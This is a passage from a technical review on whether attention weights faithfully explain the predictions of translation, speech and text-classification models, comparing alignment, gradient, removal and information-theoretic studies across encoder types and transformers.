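Here $A$ is the set of links taken from the attention weights, $S$ is the set annotators consider sure, and $P$ is the set they consider possible, including the sure ones. A lower score is better. The measure assesses plausibility because it compares attention with human judgement.

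Even a perfect translation model could benefit from attending to source words other than the one aligned with its next output word. Bahdanau and colleagues gave the example of "the man", which becomes "l'homme" in French. "The" aligns with "l'", but a model cannot choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" without information about "man".

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared the attention of two German-English models with hand-made word alignments for 508 sentence pairs. The better model, which passes each step's attention output on to the next step, had an alignment error rate of 37%, compared with 60% for a simpler model without this feedback and 31% for the statistical alignment tool GIZA++. In the better model, aligned words received 54% of the attention overall, but the share ranged from 73% for numbers to 36% for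 particles, with nouns at 68% and verbs at 49%.

The model predicted verbs better than nouns, although its attention for verbs departed from the alignments almost twice as far. If poor alignment meant poor use of the source, we would expect the opposite. When the model generated verbs, 16% of its attention to unaligned words went to adverbials, including negation, and 9% each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects, all of which can affect the form of a verb. Ghader and Monz reasonably inferred that this attention is useful, but they never altered the weights to test it, and verbs may simply be easier to predict from the target prefix.

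Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, found that alignment errors tend to occur with translation errors. They obtained the alignments with two methods of their own, which aligned words much better than attention did. A model that draws on the wrong source word may well mistranslate, but an attention peak on the wrong word doesn't necessarily mean that the model drew on it.

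Two further problems remain even when attention and alignment agree. One is contextualisation, which *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) notes in recurrent translation models too. The other is that the model computes the weights before it picks an output word. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) considers two translations that diverge at some step and continue with words for different parts of the source. Both have the same attention at that step, so it cannot explain why the model preferred one continuation. A gradient can, because it is computed for a particular output word.

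### An empty position in the source

In a translation transformer, cross-attention carries the source sentence into the decoder. It matters more than the encoder's self-attention, much of which fixed patterns can replace. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a six-layer German-English transformer and tested it on the same 508 sentence pairs. The layer that aligned best had an alignment error rate of 47.7%. Output words that wrongly attended to the source's final punctuation mark or end-of-sentence token caused 60.6% of the errors.

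These look like failures, but the vectors at those positions suggest a function. A transformer first converts each encoder output into a value vector $v_i$ and averages those, then adds the result to a representation of the target prefix. The value vector of the end token had a length close to zero in every attention head (one of several sets of attention weights computed in parallel). If the end token gets weight $a$ and its value vector is exactly zero, the average becomes

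$$\sum_{i} \alpha_{t,i} v_i = (1-a) \sum_{i \ne \text{end}} \frac{\alpha_{t,i}}{1-a}\, v_i$$

The remaining weights still determine the mixture of source words, and $a$ determines how much of that mixture the decoder receives. At $a = 0.9$, it receives only a tenth. Softmax weights cannot all be zero, but the model can get a similar effect by putting most of the weight on an empty position. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the training from five random starting points, four models emptied the end token and one emptied the final punctuation mark.

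To check when the model relied on the prefix, they added random noise to the source embeddings, scaled to 1% of each embedding's length, and kept the prefix intact. The source contribution to an output word is the variance of its probability over $N$ noisy copies $\hat x^{n}$:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{n}) - \bar P\bigr)^2$$

where $\bar P$ is the mean probability. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the target contribution. They worked through one sentence from a parliamentary debate, which opens with "ladies and gentlemen" and thanks a Mr Burtone for his report. The word "gentlemen" depended largely on the prefix, and so did "by" after "begin". The model split the name into three pieces, of which the first depended almost entirely on the source and the later ones also drew on the first. Words with a strong dependence on the prefix, such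 as "gentlemen", put much of their attention on the closing tokens.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often a word gave these closing tokens more than half its attention across the whole test set. Their figures appear below next to two other measures for German-English, both from recurrent models. The papers use slightly different sets of word classes.

| Output word | Attention on aligned words (Ghader and Monz) | Words that change under all three tests (Moradi and colleagues, 2021) | Words attending mainly to closing tokens (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) |
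|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 73% | 84% | 6.8% |
| Nouns | 68% | 63% | 24% |
| Adjectives | 66% | 68% | 13.1% |
| Adverbs | 50% | 66% | 17.3% |
| Verbs | 49% | 47% | 12.4% |
| Adpositions | 47% | 30% | 49.1% |
| Pronouns | 45% | 42% | 14% |
| Determiners | 45% | 35% | 9.4% |
| Particles | 36% | 13% | 33.9% |

The first two measures rank the word classes similarly, more likely because the source largely determines a number, so the model both attends to its counterpart and depends on doing so, whereas a particle often follows from the preceding words. The match does not make alignment a test of faithfulness. The third measure fits adpositions and particles well. It fits determiners badly, since the model rarely attends to the closing tokens when producing them, and it does so more often than expected for nouns. Some of these nouns may be later pieces of split words, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà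 list among the typical cases.

Masking the closing tokens lowered the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%, so the smaller weights often still point to a relevant source word. Comparing the weights with the word the decoder has just read in, instead of the word it is about to output, lowers the error rate to 29.8%, but this improvement is more misleading. Those weights show how well the model matches a word it already has with its source counterpart, but show much less about why it chose that word.

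The paper's full title says that attention weights "largely explain model predictions", which goes somewhat further than its evidence. It reports noise measurements mainly for one sentence, and its counts for the full test set show where attention went but not what effect it had. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) provided broader evidence by splitting each cross-attention output into the parts contributed by each source position and by the prefix. Over 1,000 sentences, the weight on the end token correlated strongly with the prefix's contribution in almost every layer. This confirms that the end token works as a control on the source, though the two quantities are closely linked by construction, because the prefix's share has to rise when the source's share shrinks. Using the contributions instead of the raw weights also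 reduced the alignment error rate to 38.8%.

When Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) by inserting an unknown token into the prefix, the source's contribution fell. Voita and colleagues cite earlier work that found hallucinating models putting nearly all their attention on the end token and punctuation. Such a heatmap can't be used to align source and output words, but it correctly shows that the model is barely using the source.

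Voita and colleagues' measurements appear to contradict this account, since they found that the source's end token influenced the translation more than any other source token. The results may differ because relevance propagation traces influence back to the input tokens, while the near-zero value vector belongs to the encoder's output at the end token's position. Inside the encoder, the end token can also affect the vectors of other words. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that only 41% of an encoder output comes from the input token at the same position, so this indirect influence could be substantial.

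### Speech translation in 2025

In a more recent paper, *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that transcribe or translate speech. To map which moments of the audio mattered for each output word, they masked random regions of it 20,000 times and recorded how much the probabilities for that word changed. They made a second map by zeroing encoder outputs instead of audio, then correlated both maps with cross-attention averaged over all layers and heads.

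| Translation | Model | Correlation with audio map | Correlation with encoder-output map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian to English | 474 million parameters | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English | 878 million parameters | 0.492 | 0.633 |
| English to Italian | 474 million parameters | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English to Italian | 878 million parameters | 0.551 | 0.683 |

Attention agrees better with the encoder-output map in every row. The difference roughly shows how much the encoder's mixing of information obscures a heatmap. But agreement is far from complete even for the vectors that cross-attention averages directly, so this mixing cannot be the only problem.

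The "half" in the title needs some care because it treats a correlation as a share. Papi and colleagues describe correlations of 0.49 to 0.63, a range that includes their transcription results, as attention capturing 49 to 63% of the input's relevance. In a linear fit, however, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance. Their deletion test on English transcription is easier to interpret. They removed the audio in order of importance and measured how quickly the transcript deteriorated, with higher scores for a better ranking. Cross-attention scored 41.2, and the audio map scored 52.9 when reduced to the same time resolution.

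Papi and colleagues also normalised the weights before computing the correlations, to limit the effect of positions that attract attention regardless of content. Their results therefore concern which parts of the audio the model used. They do not show whether the weight on an empty position tracks how much a speech model uses the audio at all.

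## How recurrent, convolutional and context-free encoders change what the weights show

In the speech models of Papi and colleagues, cross-attention agreed better with the importance of the encoder's output vectors than with that of the audio. Researchers can test the effect of the encoder more cleanly in text classifiers, where they can swap the encoder and keep the attention layer. When the encoder mixes less information between words, the attention weights usually track the importance of the words more closely. Recurrent encoders nevertheless ranked best in one comparison, because it measured the information in hidden states rather than the influence of words.

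### How far an encoder carries a word

A recurrent encoder, such as a bidirectional LSTM or GRU, can carry information from any word to any position. A convolutional encoder computes each position's vector from a fixed window of neighbouring words. The widest window was five words in Serrano and Smith's models and seven in Jain and Wallace's, so a word could affect vectors up to two or three positions away, respectively. A context-free encoder transforms each word's embedding separately, so no information moves between words.

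These are upper limits, and a trained encoder need not use its full reach. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how much of it LSTM classifiers do use. For each hidden state, they computed how strongly its length responds to a small change in each of the $n$ input words, and turned the results into shares $g_1, \dots, g_n$ that sum to 1. The normalised entropy of these shares is

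$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \log g_i$$

The normalized entropy $\tilde H$ is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same influence. The average was 0.71 on IMDb, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. Having $n^{\tilde H}$ equally influential words would give the same entropy, which works out to about 40 words for a typical hidden state in a 179-word film review and about 15 in a 19-word SST sentence.

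Recurrent encoders in translation seem to keep information closer to the words it came from. When Moradi and colleagues gave their decoder only the last hidden state, the function words it most often still produced were those that usually end a sentence, such as full stops and question marks. They suggest that training with attention spreads information about the source sentence over many states, from which the decoder can select. A classifier outputs only one label, so it depends less on keeping information about each word separate.

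A simplified encoder shows what mixing does to the polarity scores. Let $u_t$ be the score that word $t$ would have by itself and $\bar u$ the average of these scores. Suppose that each hidden state keeps a share $1-\kappa$ of its own word's score and takes the rest from the average:

$$s_t = (1-\kappa)\,u_t + \kappa\,\bar u$$

The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks by the factor $1-\kappa$, and so does the largest change in output that new weights can cause. In the invented medical record from earlier, "insulin" scores 5 and the other four words score −1. With $\kappa = 0.9$, these scores become 0.68 and 0.08. Swapping the weights of "insulin" and "home" flipped the label without mixing, but now every score is positive and favours diabetes, so no set of weights can flip it.

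The prediction still depends on "insulin", which is the only reason the other positions have positive scores. Grouping the output score by word instead of by position makes this visible:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Bigl[(1-\kappa)\,\alpha_i + \frac{\kappa}{T}\Bigr]u_i$$

In a heatmap, "insulin" has 16 times the weight of any other word (0.80 against 0.05). But the factors in square brackets, which determine each word's actual effect, are 0.26 for "insulin" and 0.185 for each other word, a ratio of only 1.4.

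If an encoder mixes information across words evenly, the attention heatmap exaggerates the differences between words but keeps their ranking. Real encoders mix unevenly, so they can also change the ranking.

### Correlations by encoder and by task

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients for a bidirectional LSTM and for a context-free encoder, which they call "average". The table gives the mean Kendall's τ, with a range where they report the labels separately. The last column compares the LSTM's weights with leave-one-out importance.

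| Dataset | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, context-free | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
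| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| CNN (news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Removing the context raises τ on every dataset. The average rises from 0.36 to 0.71 across the seven classification datasets and from 0.23 to 0.69 across the four question-answering datasets.

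The task has a smaller effect and, as in Kitada and Iyatomi's experiments, agreement with gradients is no higher on the tasks that most need attention. With an LSTM, the weights agree with gradients less in question answering than in film-review classification. A likely reason is that the encoder has already passed information from one word to another, as in the story about Sandra. Gradients can reflect the influence of her name, while the attention weights mark only the position from which the model reads its answer.

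Part of the contrast between encoders follows from how the gradient works. With the attention weights held fixed, the importance of word $i$ is proportional to

$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_i}\Bigr|$$

where $\partial s_t/\partial x_i$ is the response of position $t$'s polarity score to word $i$. In a context-free model, word $i$ affects only its own position, so the sum reduces to one term and $\alpha_i$ multiplies all of it. Some agreement between weights and gradients is then guaranteed. In an LSTM, the word's own weight is one of $T$ weights that determine its influence. Leave-one-out is a more independent check, because it deletes the word and lets the model compute new weights. By that measure too, the context-free encoder scored higher, by about 0.375 on average.

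The better correlations can come with much lower accuracy. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a similar context-free model that was only slightly less accurate than the LSTM on IMDb (88.3% against 89.5%) and SNLI (75.4% against 78.2%), but far less accurate on the one-fact bAbI task (42% against 99%) and CNN (37% against 63%). The high τ values for question answering therefore come from models that answer badly, and we can't infer from them what a heatmap from a good question-answering model would show.

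Jain and Wallace acknowledge that nobody can say how high τ would have to be for the weights to count as an explanation. Statistical significance does not provide a threshold because it depends heavily on text length. On CNN's long articles, a τ of 0.20 is significant in 99% of cases, while on SST a τ of nearly 0.4 is significant in fewer than 60%. In response to the concern that irrelevant words add noise, they mainly argue that gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other much better than they do with attention, but SNLI is an exception.

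The measured agreement between attention and gradients depends heavily on the choice of correlation. Mohankumar and colleagues consider Kendall's τ misleading because it is so sensitive to the order of the many words with tiny weights. They used Pearson's correlation, which compares the sizes of the values, so a few large weights can dominate it. For their ordinary LSTM, attention and gradients correlated at 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace's τ is only about 0.1. Much of the disagreement in recurrent classifiers may therefore concern words whose weights are too small to stand out in a heatmap. Question answering still had lower correlations, at 0.58 on CNN and between 0.16 and 0.56 on bAbI.

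Jain and Wallace also tested convolutional encoders, which they describe as falling between recurrent and context-free ones, but they published those correlations only on the project's website. Later removal experiments provide more detailed evidence on convolution.

### Removing hidden states until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, using six architectures on each of four datasets. Yahoo Answers is labeled by topic, with ten topics. The other three datasets contain reviews labeled by rating, with ten possible ratings in their IMDb dataset and five each in Amazon and Yelp. Half of the models are hierarchical, with a final attention layer over sentences, and half are flat, with one attention layer over all the words. Each design has three versions, with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or no encoder. Their tests alter only the final attention layer.

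They first removed a single weight, either the largest or another chosen at random. These are the results for the hierarchical recurrent models, as percentages of test texts.

| Dataset | Only the largest flips the decision | Only the random one does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
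| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When exactly one of the two removals flips the decision, it is the removal of the largest weight in 75 to 90% of cases. The weights therefore contain information about importance, but this conclusion rests on roughly a tenth of the texts.

For the rest, Serrano and Smith kept removing hidden states until the decision flipped, and compared four orders of removal: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. Since the output score is $S = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, its derivative with respect to $\alpha_t$ is the polarity score $s_t$, which a heatmap leaves out. Ordering by gradient therefore amounts to ordering by polarity score, and the product orders positions by their whole contribution, $\alpha_t s_t$.

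In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, removing positions in gradient order flipped the decision with fewer removals than attention order did in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order did. Ordering by the product of attention and gradient often did slightly better still. But in 14 of the 24 models, removing the single most attended position flipped more decisions than removing the one with the highest gradient. The top attention weight is therefore somewhat more reliable than the order of the first twenty.

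The number of attention weights that had to be removed to change a model's decision depended heavily on the encoder. Flat recurrent models took many removals, even though their largest weights were removed early. Flat convolutional models took far fewer, and models without an encoder took fewer still. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked positions about as well as gradients or better, although ranking by the product of the two often took fewer removals than either. Hierarchical models showed the same trend more weakly. They weight so few sentences that a convolution reaching two neighbours on each side already covers much of the text.

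Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words over many positions. In the medical record, this delays the flip. Without mixing, removing "insulin" leaves only negative scores, so the label changes after one of the five positions is removed. With $\kappa = 0.9$, all five scores are positive, so the label holds until every position is removed, in any order. A late flip therefore shows mainly that the positions favor the same label. Only comparing removal orders on the same model tests whether attention ranks the positions well.

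Models without an encoder may also flip early because their decisions are more fragile. Random removal also flipped their decisions sooner, especially on Amazon. These models were less accurate too, with the flat versions scoring 3 to 6 percentage points below their recurrent counterparts.

### Deleting words with five encoders

Serrano and Smith deleted hidden states, which may contain information from many words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted the words themselves and ran the model again. Their main aim was to test a modification of attention, but they also report results for ordinary attention with five encoders, including the transformer BERT with an extra attention layer on top. These results are averages over five classification datasets and two scoring formulas.

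| Encoder | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word: attention | Same, weight × gradient | Share of words deleted before a flip: attention | Same, weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% | 5.7% | 59% | 52% |
| GRU | 6.2% | 8.3% | 57% | 43% |
| LSTM | 6.2% | 8.3% | 56% | 44% |
| Convolutional | 9.3% | 13.9% | 45% | 27% |
| Context-free | 8.0% | 13.7% | 41% | 17% |

Encoders that can mix information across the whole text do worse on all four measures. The convolutional encoder does close to as well as the context-free one, and slightly better on single words, so mixing information between nearby words seems to do little harm.

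The dataset matters more than the encoder. When words are deleted in order of attention weight, the average share deleted before the model's decision flips ranges from 28% for the anaemia records to 88% for the tweets about drug reactions. An encoder's result on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

In the context-free row, the attention order requires more than twice as many deletions as the product and about twice as many as the gradient order (21%). Serrano and Smith, however, found attention and gradients roughly equal in models without an encoder. The scoring formula may explain part of this difference. Serrano and Smith used only additive attention, while half of Chrysostomou and Aletras's models use the scaled dot product. Across Chrysostomou and Aletras's encoders, the attention order required deleting 44% of the words with the additive formula and 60% with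 the dot product. Jain and Wallace had found the two formulas broadly comparable, so the difference between them does not appear in every test.

### Recurrent weights in a context-free model

A low correlation or a late flip does not show whether an LSTM's heavy weights fall on informative words whose evidence the encoder has also copied elsewhere, or on uninformative words whose vectors hold a summary. Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-level model, which can take its attention weights from an LSTM, helps to distinguish these cases because a heavy weight on "was" gives it only that word. The table shows all its F1 scores.

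| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from an imitating LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights beat uniform ones on all four datasets, so its heavy weights must fall largely on words that are informative in themselves. The LSTM's weights even beat those the word-level model learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights encode a model-independent measure of word importance.

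Context may contribute to that advantage. The LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text, so it can give "good" little weight in "not a good film". The word-level model then benefits from the negation without processing it.

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence of what a recurrent encoder makes possible. On IMDb, the LSTM trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention reaches an F1 of 0.905, matching the original, yet the word-level model performs far worse with this LSTM's weights than with uniform ones. The imitating model must be using information in the hidden states at uninformative words. Anemia is the exception, probably because the imitating model's weights stayed closer to the original ones there.

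Meister and colleagues found that attention weights can be moved far from their learned values without lowering accuracy only if the encoder adapts. When they kept a trained LSTM's parameters fixed and changed only its attention weights, accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained a new model from scratch towards weights just as far from the originals, accuracy stayed at 90%. They infer that the new model redistributed the information among its hidden states.

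### Why one measure favours recurrent encoders

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They tested whether the most attended hidden states are also the most informative about the model's output. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight, then pooled the states of each rank across the dataset. They sorted the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters so that they could estimate each pool's mutual information with the output, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the output. They then compared the pools' order by attention with their order by information, using a version of Kendall's τ that penalises errors near the top more heavily.

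The LSTM with additive attention had the highest average, 0.92, followed by the convolutional encoder with additive attention at 0.88. Across all encoders, additive attention averaged 0.80 and the scaled dot product 0.45. If the three encoders count equally, the context-free encoder with additive attention must have averaged about 0.60. Scores dropped on question answering and inference, most sharply for the context-free encoder.

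Mixing helps a model on this measure for the same reason that it hurts on the others. A hidden state that summarises the whole text carries much more information about the output, whichever word it belongs to, than the vector of a single word does, particularly when the answer depends on how several words relate. Mutual information also counts what a hidden state contains whether or not the classifier used it. Because each pool combines states from the whole test set, the measure obscures errors in individual texts, which someone looking at one heatmap would need to know about.

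When Wen and colleagues repeated the test on imitating LSTMs like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, the score fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions and both do very well on this measure while producing clearly different heatmaps. The measure does not identify which words were responsible for a prediction, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not yet connect the hidden states to the input.

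Meister and colleagues help to reconcile the results by correlating an LSTM's attention weights with importance measured at the input words and, separately, at the hidden states.

| Dataset | Gradients at words | Gradients at hidden states | Leave-one-out at words | Leave-one-out at hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
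| SST | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The weights fit the hidden states much better than they fit the words. As with the context-free encoder, some of this agreement is built in. The gradient at a hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_t} = \alpha_t\Bigl[\theta + (s_t - S)\,\frac{\partial e_t}{\partial h_t}\Bigr]$$

and the attention weight multiplies the whole expression. The gap between the two levels is nevertheless real, because a hidden state's influence does pass through its own weight, while a word's influence in an LSTM also passes through the weights of other positions.

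Most of the disagreement between the studies comes from whether they tested words or hidden states. Recurrent encoders did badly when Jain and Wallace, and Chrysostomou and Aletras, tested words, but did well when Wen and colleagues tested hidden states. Serrano and Smith also tested hidden states but found attention a poor guide in recurrent models, a difference explained by the number of states removed. The effect of removing one state is proportional to its weight, as long as the weight is small. As more states are removed, the rescaled weights of the remaining states grow, and the outcome depends increasingly on their polarity scores, which attention does not show.

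Sharper attention weights still agree with gradients better at the hidden states than at the words. Meister and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, a function that sets many weights to exactly zero. Agreement at the hidden states rose to 0.97 or 0.98, partly because a state with zero weight also has a zero gradient. At the words, agreement fell slightly to 0.31 on IMDb, barely changed on 20 Newsgroups and rose to 0.45 on SST. But Wen and colleagues found that nearly equal weights poorly reflect even the information in hidden states. When they changed softmax to produce more uneven weights, 85 of 99 models scored at least as high as before.

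### Keeping hidden states distinct

If mixing is the cause, an LSTM that mixes less should give more faithful weights. Mohankumar and colleagues tested a related idea by adding conicity, their measure of how similar the hidden states are, to the training loss. On IMDb, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell more on the CNN dataset, from 63.1% to 58.2%.

With more distinct hidden states, decisions flipped after fewer weights were removed on several datasets, and shuffling the weights changed the output more. Both effects are expected whenever the hidden states differ more, whether or not the states correspond to their own words. Comparisons with the input are better evidence of that correspondence. Pearson's correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews and from 0.16 to 0.70 on the two-fact bAbI task. The share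 of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. On IMDb, the words that a separate network had selected as sufficient for the prediction received 76% of the attention, up from 47%. On SNLI, however, the correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51, so distinct hidden states are not enough on every task.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) used a word-level training objective that, according to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), strengthens the connection between each hidden state and the word it represents. Tutek and Šnajder report that this makes attention a more credible source of faithful explanations for recurrent models.

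Chrysostomou and Aletras instead left the encoder unchanged and multiplied each position's contribution by a learned score $r_t$ that depends only on the word, giving $c = \sum_t \alpha_t r_t h_t$. With the simplest version of this score, deleting an LSTM's words in order of weight times gradient flipped the decision after 20% of the words were removed, down from 44% without the score. Ranking by weight alone improved much less, from 56% to 48%, and deleting only the most attended word flipped fewer decisions than before (4.8% against 6.2%). A heatmap of $\alpha_t$ does not show $r_t$, which also scales each position's contribution.

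## Transformers: many attention layers instead of one

Chrysostomou and Aletras put an attention layer on top of BERT and treated BERT as one more encoder. But BERT already contains attention, which is the only part of the model that moves information between words. Changing a transformer's attention weights therefore alters the encoder itself, whereas changing those of an LSTM classifier leaves the encoder unchanged. When researchers changed the weights in transformers, performance fell by anything from a few per cent to near-collapse. Most of the difference comes from what they replaced the learned weights with and whether the rest of the model could adapt.

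### Attention as the encoder

A transformer layer starts with a vector $x_i$ for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each attention head derives a query, a key and a value $v_i$ from every vector. Scaled dot products of token $i$'s query with all the keys, followed by softmax, give the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Every token is therefore a query, with its own set of weights over the text. Several heads do this in parallel with different learned matrices, and the layer adds their outputs to the vector it started from:

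$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h} W_h \sum_{j} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_j$$

The first term is the residual path, which carries each token's vector forward without mixing in other tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer takes the result as its input.

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 matrices of attention weights. For a review of 179 tokens, that makes about 4.6 million weights, compared with 179 in a single-layer classifier. A heatmap of one head shows only one of these matrices. It also leaves out the residual path, which carries a token's own vector forward even if no head gives that token any weight. From the second layer on, the weights apply to vectors that already contain information from other words, as an LSTM's hidden states do.

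When BERT classifies a text in the usual way, the classifier uses only the final vector of a marker token at the start. The marker is the same for every text, so all information about a particular text must have reached that position through attention.

### Six replacements for the learned weights

"Removing attention" from a transformer can mean several things. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens, and row $i$ of a head's matrix contains token $i$'s attention weights over the text.

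| Replacement | New weights | What each token receives from the head |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $1/n$ everywhere | The same plain average of the text |
| Permuted | The learned weights of each row, shuffled | A mixture as peaked as before, from random positions |
| Constant | The head's average matrix over many texts | The mixture it usually gets at that position |
| Fixed pattern | Weights set by hand, such as 1 on the previous token | A mixture that depends only on position |
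| Identity | 1 on the token itself, 0 elsewhere | Its own value vector |
| Pruned | 0 everywhere | Nothing |

The last two stop all mixing between tokens if they apply to every head. Uniform attention still mixes tokens, but it adds the same vector to every position, so only the residual path keeps their representations distinct.

A short calculation shows how far three of these replacements move the weights. Let $a$ be one row of learned weights, which varies between texts of length $n$, and let $c$ be its average. The mean squared distances from $a$ are

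$$\text{constant: } \mathbb{E}\sum_j a_j^2 - \sum_j c_j^2, \qquad \text{uniform: } \mathbb{E}\sum_j a_j^2 - \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{permuted: } 2\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\sum_j a_j^2 - \frac{1}{n}\Bigr)$$

Since $\sum_j c_j^2$ is never below $1/n$, the constant average is at least as close to the learned weights as uniform attention is, and at most half as far away as shuffled weights. If a head always puts all its weight on the previous token in texts of 20 tokens, the distance is 0 for the constant average, 0.95 for uniform attention and 1.90 for shuffled weights. For a head that attends to a particular kind of word, which is equally likely to be anywhere, the distances are 0.95, 0.95 and 1.90. Constant attention thus preserves heads that work by position and disables heads that work by content, while shuffling damages both. The distances measure only the change in the weights, and how much that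 change matters also depends on the value vectors.

### Shuffling one layer after another

In 2019, Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in progressively more layers of two transformers: BERT, fine-tuned on single-text and sentence-pair tasks, and a standard translation transformer. They plotted the change in performance but gave no exact figures. Performance dropped substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification, where shuffling had lowered the scores of their single-layer and hierarchical classifiers by about 4 points on average.

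They explain the difference with their gate argument, which does not cover self-attention because the queries vary with the input. The architecture could explain it more simply. In the recurrent classifier, the attention weights were shuffled after the encoder had processed the text. In BERT, shuffling disrupts the encoding itself, including the only way information from the words reaches the marker token. Each shuffled layer also passes distorted vectors to the next, which computes its queries and keys from them. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the role of a variable query.

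In the translation model, shuffling did the most harm in cross-attention and in the first step of the decoder. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this to the decoder being almost cut off from the source sentence. Their explanation fits cross-attention, which is the decoder's only access to the source. The decoder's self-attention reads only the translation so far, so shuffling it can affect how the decoder uses the source only indirectly, for example by distorting the queries that cross-attention uses.

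### Constant averages in six frozen models

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) made a gentler change to the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in base and large sizes. They replaced each head's attention matrix with its average over a task's unlabelled training texts, so the head used the same matrix for every input. They froze the rest of the model and trained a small classifier on the vectors it produced. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the unaltered model.

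Averaging attention by position makes sense only if each position means roughly the same thing in every text. Hassid and colleagues therefore moved the end marker to the last position of the input and, in two-sentence tasks, put the separator exactly in the middle. This set-up favours constant attention, because a head that usually attends to the separator can still do so with constant weights.

With every matrix constant, performance fell by 8% on average. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-base, with identity and zero matrices for comparison. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases. MNLI is the MultiNLI inference dataset. The last two columns are tagging tasks, in which the model labels every word.

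| Attention matrices | CoLA | MRPC | SST-2 | MNLI | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Constant average | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Identity | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Zero (all heads pruned) | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Hassid and colleagues write that no score fell by more than 20%. If that percentage is relative, as their 8% average is, the CoLA results contradict it. The drop from 0.47 to 0.31 is 34%, and RoBERTa-large's drop from 0.53 to 0.34 is 36%. On a scale of 0 to 100, these drops are 16 and 19 points, so the 20% may mean 20 points.

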